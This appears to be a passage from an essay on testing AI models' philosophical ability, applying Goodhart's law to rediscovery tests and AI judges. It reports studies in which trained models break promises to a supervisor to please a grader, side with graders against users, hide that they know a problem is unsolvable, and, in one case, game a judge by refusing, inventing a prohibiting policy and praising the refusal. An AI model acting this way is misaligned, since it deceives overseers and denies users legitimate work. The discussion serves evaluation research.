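In philosophy, some of the error would come from what happened to be in a model's training data. A model trained on many legal cases might be unusually quick at finding counterexamples, and so get the top score on a test full of targets like Gettier's without being any better on Newcomb's problem.

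Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true competence, and both follow a bell curve. The top scorer among 100 models will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its expected competence is only 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations above average, whereas a perfect test would have found a model at about 2.5. There is also about an 8% chance that the top scorer is less competent than the average model.

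This is the mildest case, because the top-scoring model is still much better than a random pick, and a tester who knows the correlation can correct for the gap between score and competence. Testing more models also keeps helping. The best of 10,000 would score about 3.9 and have an expected competence of about 1.9. But the score becomes less useful for comparing the models that developers keep. If they keep only the top tenth, the correlation between score and competence among those models is only about 0.23.

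The calculation assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when they are common enough, competence can fall as scores rise among the top scorers. Leakage could cause errors this large. If a bad filter left Gettier's paper in the training data of one of the hundred models, and this added five standard deviations to its score, that model would almost certainly score highest, but its expected competence would be about average.

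### When the relationship itself changes

Selection can also push a system beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship. This is called extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary models, the ones that find more objections are probably better philosophers, but a system selected very hard for finding objections might object to everything. On Newcomb's problem, it would have a strong case against CDT, EDT and FDT but no idea which theory to accept despite the objections. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change in behavior. A tester couldn't correct for it just by discounting high scores.

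In causal Goodhart, developers change something that raises the score without raising competence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic grader may learn to favor length. Training a model on that grader's scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Famous philosophical advances also share features that don't make them right. Many are short, attack a well-known view and provoke decades of replies. A model trained on enough of them could learn to guess which arguments a historian would call important. Asked about Newcomb's problem, it might answer that there is no real difference between causing an outcome and being evidence for it, because a paper showing that would be famous.

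Training models to rediscover settled philosophy can weaken the correlation between doing that and answering open questions. Manheim and Garrabrant describe students whose scores on two tests are correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains test-taking skills, the scores will probably become less correlated.

The same can happen to a rediscovery test. In the earlier case, competent systems pass 80% of the time and the others 40%, so a pass raises a tester's confidence that a system is competent from 30% to 46%. If developers then train every system on past targets until the competent ones pass 95% of the time and the others 90%, a pass raises that confidence only to 31%. The correlation between passing and being competent falls from 0.37 to 0.08, though no system has become less competent. The tester may not notice, because working out each group's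 new pass rate requires knowing which systems are competent.

### Learning to please the grader

In the remaining type, adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals responds to the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A model could act like the cobra breeders if training taught it to pursue the grader's approval instead of the right answer.

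This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that tries to do the task well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, so the copies had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

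They then gave the copies a coding task in which each copy has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but can finish the task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted than the early version's did. Harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, changed in a similar way. Over the run, the models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, but the way they resolved conflicts among those three changed comparatively little. These results come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, so they may not hold for other models or for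 philosophy.

If it does hold, a rediscovery test is poorly suited to catching the problem, because on a settled question the answer that pleases the grader is usually also the correct one. Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer to check against, and a model of this kind would presumably argue for whatever it expected its graders to like.

Testers could adapt the method by training one copy of a model on documents in which philosophy graders favor one-boxing and another on documents in which they favor two-boxing, then asking both for their best argument. If each copy argued for its graders' view, operators should give the conclusion very little weight. Just telling a model what its graders prefer probably wouldn't work, because Højmark and colleagues found that some models treat such a statement as a trap and side with users to look good.

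### Settled answers to unsettled questions

Training can also affect how models do philosophy when it includes no philosophical tests. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay from August 2026, discusses reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the final answer. Such training usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The essay warns that models may then learn to give definite answers to questions whose best answer is "nobody knows" or "the question is confused". A version saved before most of this training might be better at philosophy.

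The essay's evidence for overconfidence is that o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. But those questions have answers, so the result doesn't measure how models treat unsettled ones. The author knows of no measurement of how that treatment changes as models get more of this kind of training, and suggests asking them questions like "Which moral theory is correct?" to see whether they push back.

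*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest measurement. It contains over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some are moral dilemmas. Two models trained for reasoning declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they came from, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly made it better at declining, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers made it worse.

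That fits the essay's argument well, but questions with unknown answers were the one category that leading models handled fairly well. Those models are also old now, though *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in newer reasoning models and reduced it by changing the reward, so the damage may be fixable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't indicate this in their answers. If this is also true in philosophy, the training has changed the models' disposition more than their capability.

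Some evidence also counts against the essay. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) raises the related worry that safety training discourages models from questioning accepted ideas, but finds that newer and larger models are generally better at judging philosophical arguments. Any harm from training therefore hasn't outweighed the other improvements on that task. But a comparison of released models can't isolate the effect of one stage of training, and judging an argument isn't the same as leaving a question open. The essay also concedes that the training it questions helps models check their steps and hold a long argument together.

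Training on rediscovery tests would create the same incentive, since they give no credit for concluding that the arguments don't decide a question.

### An AI judge of philosophy

Developers who want to train models on open questions need a source of reward, and philosophers are too slow and expensive to read millions of attempts. An AI judge is the obvious substitute, but the essay's author objects that it would push the model toward positions the judge already favors. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts with one another, so a judge that rates defenses of FDT slightly above equally good defenses of CDT will make the CDT defenses rarer with each round.

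Experiments on simple factual questions show that a small bias in the judge can spread to questions outside the training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer a question or say "I don't know". In one experiment, the 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly. The judge was strict and a little less sure about these than about other capitals, so it rejected eleven of the twelve. The trained model then said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capitals that it had known but never trained on. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still knew most of them.

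In a separate experiment, Yue and Vance edited the verdicts on only those twelve questions, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. One of the two models refused most of the capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal that a category was missing.

A judge of philosophy could have a similar mild doubt about a type of argument, such as one that rejects the question as confused. The trained model might stop making such arguments altogether, and its average grade wouldn't show it. Philosophical arguments vary much more than capitals do, so the effect could be weaker, but it would also be harder to find.

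Adding more judges doesn't solve this. When Yue and Vance used a majority vote of five, the two models still refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, because the judges shared the doubt. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AIs' philosophical conclusions where different models converge, but models can also converge because their judges had the same bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges scored other models higher the more those models resembled the judge. The correlation averaged 0.84, and some of it remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

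A judge's preferences can spread to another model through scores on unrelated material. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a favorite animal and had it score another model's lists of invented syllables or numbers. In 17 of 46 versions, the model's own preferences shifted measurably toward that animal. The models were tiny and the shifts small, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Using an unrelated judge may therefore help against hidden preferences, though several of Yue and Vance's judges still passed on their doubts to unrelated models.

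Models can also learn to fool a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a judge model that reasons before it scores. The small model learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that prohibited it, and praise its own refusal. Its responses beat those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by a different, much stronger model.

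Rejecting the question is sometimes the best reply in philosophy, so this trick would be hard to rule out there. A model could call Newcomb's problem ill-formed, cite a principle it had made up, and praise its own answer as cautious. So training could produce too many settled answers or too few, depending on the reward.

Yue and Vance managed without a judge by rewarding the answer that most of the untrained model's samples agreed on. This works for capitals because the model's most common answer is usually right. But a model that already picks FDT 100 times out of 100 would learn only to keep picking it. An AI judge would add a second opinion, but it might not be a good one, since the best model tested on TASTE agreed with experts about research proposals only 60% of the time.

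### Defenses and what they cost

The simplest defense is to use rediscovery tests only to measure models, never to train them or adjust methods. Developers who did this would give up the chance to improve one of the few philosophical scores they could, and their competitors might not. A company that tested several models and released the best would still be selecting for the score, but the effect would be milder than training on it. Training on other subjects could also change a model's philosophy, as training on simple games changed Kimi's view of decision theory, and a test that had never been used for training would be a good way to detect such changes.

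Testers can also keep the target secret until developers have submitted a system, as Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) do in *The Einstein Test*, so that nobody can prepare for it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the target was a fair choice, and in philosophy developers could guess most of the possible targets. They could also train for the type of target without knowing which one was coming. For example, a model that has practiced finding counterexamples to five hundred definitions is prepared to find Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

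Evaluators could also grade the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating work from evaluating the process that produced it, and expects most real evaluation to mix the two. The essay on training checkpoints proposes that philosophers check whether a model noticed a trap in the question, weighed the alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. This would expose a model that had only learned to guess what historians admire. But such grading takes a lot of expert time, and if developers train on the grades, models will learn to write reasoning that philosophers like.

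A model may also be influenced by things it doesn't mention in what it writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Finally, testers can use each target only once. After a test result is published, developers know the target and can train later models on it, deliberately or not. Testers can avoid this by choosing a new target, but the history of philosophy contains a limited number of them.

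### How many targets there are

Talkie's training data ends in 1930, so a tester might start by listing philosophical advances since then. This list is one attempt.

| Kind of advance | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Theorems | Gödel on the limits of formal proof (1931), Tarski on defining truth (1933), Arrow on voting (1951), Harsanyi on adding up people's welfare (1955), Lewis on the probability of "if" statements (1976) |
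| Refutations | Church on Ayer's criterion for meaningful statements (1949), Geach on expressivism (1960s), Gettier on knowledge (1963), Plantinga on whether God and evil are logically incompatible (1974) |
| New accounts | Turing on mechanical procedures (1936), Kripke on the logic of necessity (1959), Kripke on how names refer (1970) |
| New puzzles | Moore on "it's raining but I don't believe it" (1942), Hempel on whether a white shoe is evidence that all ravens are black (1945), Goodman on which patterns we can expect to continue (1946), Newcomb's problem (1969), the non-identity problem about people who would otherwise never have existed (1976), the doomsday argument (1983) |

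The list now has 18 items. A system could reach five of them, the theorems, mainly through mathematical ability, which leaves 13. Some of those are doubtful too, because philosophers still argue about names, and they agree mainly that the puzzles need explaining, not on how to explain them. A specialist could probably double those 13 to about 26.

The available targets are enough for two tests of ten targets each, so a developer that tested a new model every three months would run out within a year. Ten targets is also a small sample, so a system that succeeds on 60% of such targets in the long run would still get four or fewer right about one time in six.

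Many of the targets also build on work from after 1930. Church refuted a revised criterion that A. J. Ayer introduced in 1946, so the training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff would not include the criterion to be refuted. Testers would need vintage models with several cutoffs, or a reliable way to remove targets from modern models.

Philosophy journals contain many smaller advances, such as an objection that led a philosopher to withdraw an argument. Using these would provide many more test cases and make them harder for developers to predict. But they are likely to be easier than the famous advances, which would worsen the bias toward tractable problems. Unpublished arguments, like the unpublished proofs in First Proof, would provide more cases too, but few people would have checked that they were sound.

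### Whether the training could teach philosophy

Philosophy students learn largely by working through past advances. They read the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, look for what is wrong with it, and compare their objections with Gettier's. Most people think this makes students better philosophers, and it might make models better too. If so, developers who refused to train models on past advances, in order to keep those advances as a test, would be giving up a good way to teach philosophy.

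Some evidence from science is encouraging. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on how the research community received past papers. Its judgment carried over to papers from later years and to fields it hadn't trained on. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2026), small models trained step by step in scientific argument improved substantially, including in kinds of conversation they hadn't practiced.

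These results are inconclusive. A model that can predict how the community will receive a paper has learned something general, but that may be the skill of predicting what historians will call important. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a model's research ideas, but other AI models judged the improvement, so the model may have learned what those models rate highly.

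Yue and Vance's experiments are more discouraging. Giving the grader every correct answer corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. But facts such as capital cities have to be learned one by one, so the result may not apply to philosophy, where finding one counterexample may well help with finding the next.

A fair experiment would train one copy of a model on past refutations and give a second copy the same amount of unrelated training. It would then ask both copies to rediscover a different kind of result, such as Turing's account of mechanical procedures. The test would also include sound claims that the copies should not try to refute and questions that have no answer. If the training taught philosophy, the first copy should do better on all of these. If that copy improved only at refuting definitions, then it learned how to pass the test rather than how to do philosophy.

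The two copies should also write about open questions, and philosophers should grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Under King's standard for the strongest evidence, testers should record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and any human help before anyone knows the result.

The shortage of targets would also limit the experiment. If the trained copy reached six of ten new targets and the other copy reached four, the difference could easily be luck, and testers would have used up ten of their 26 targets.
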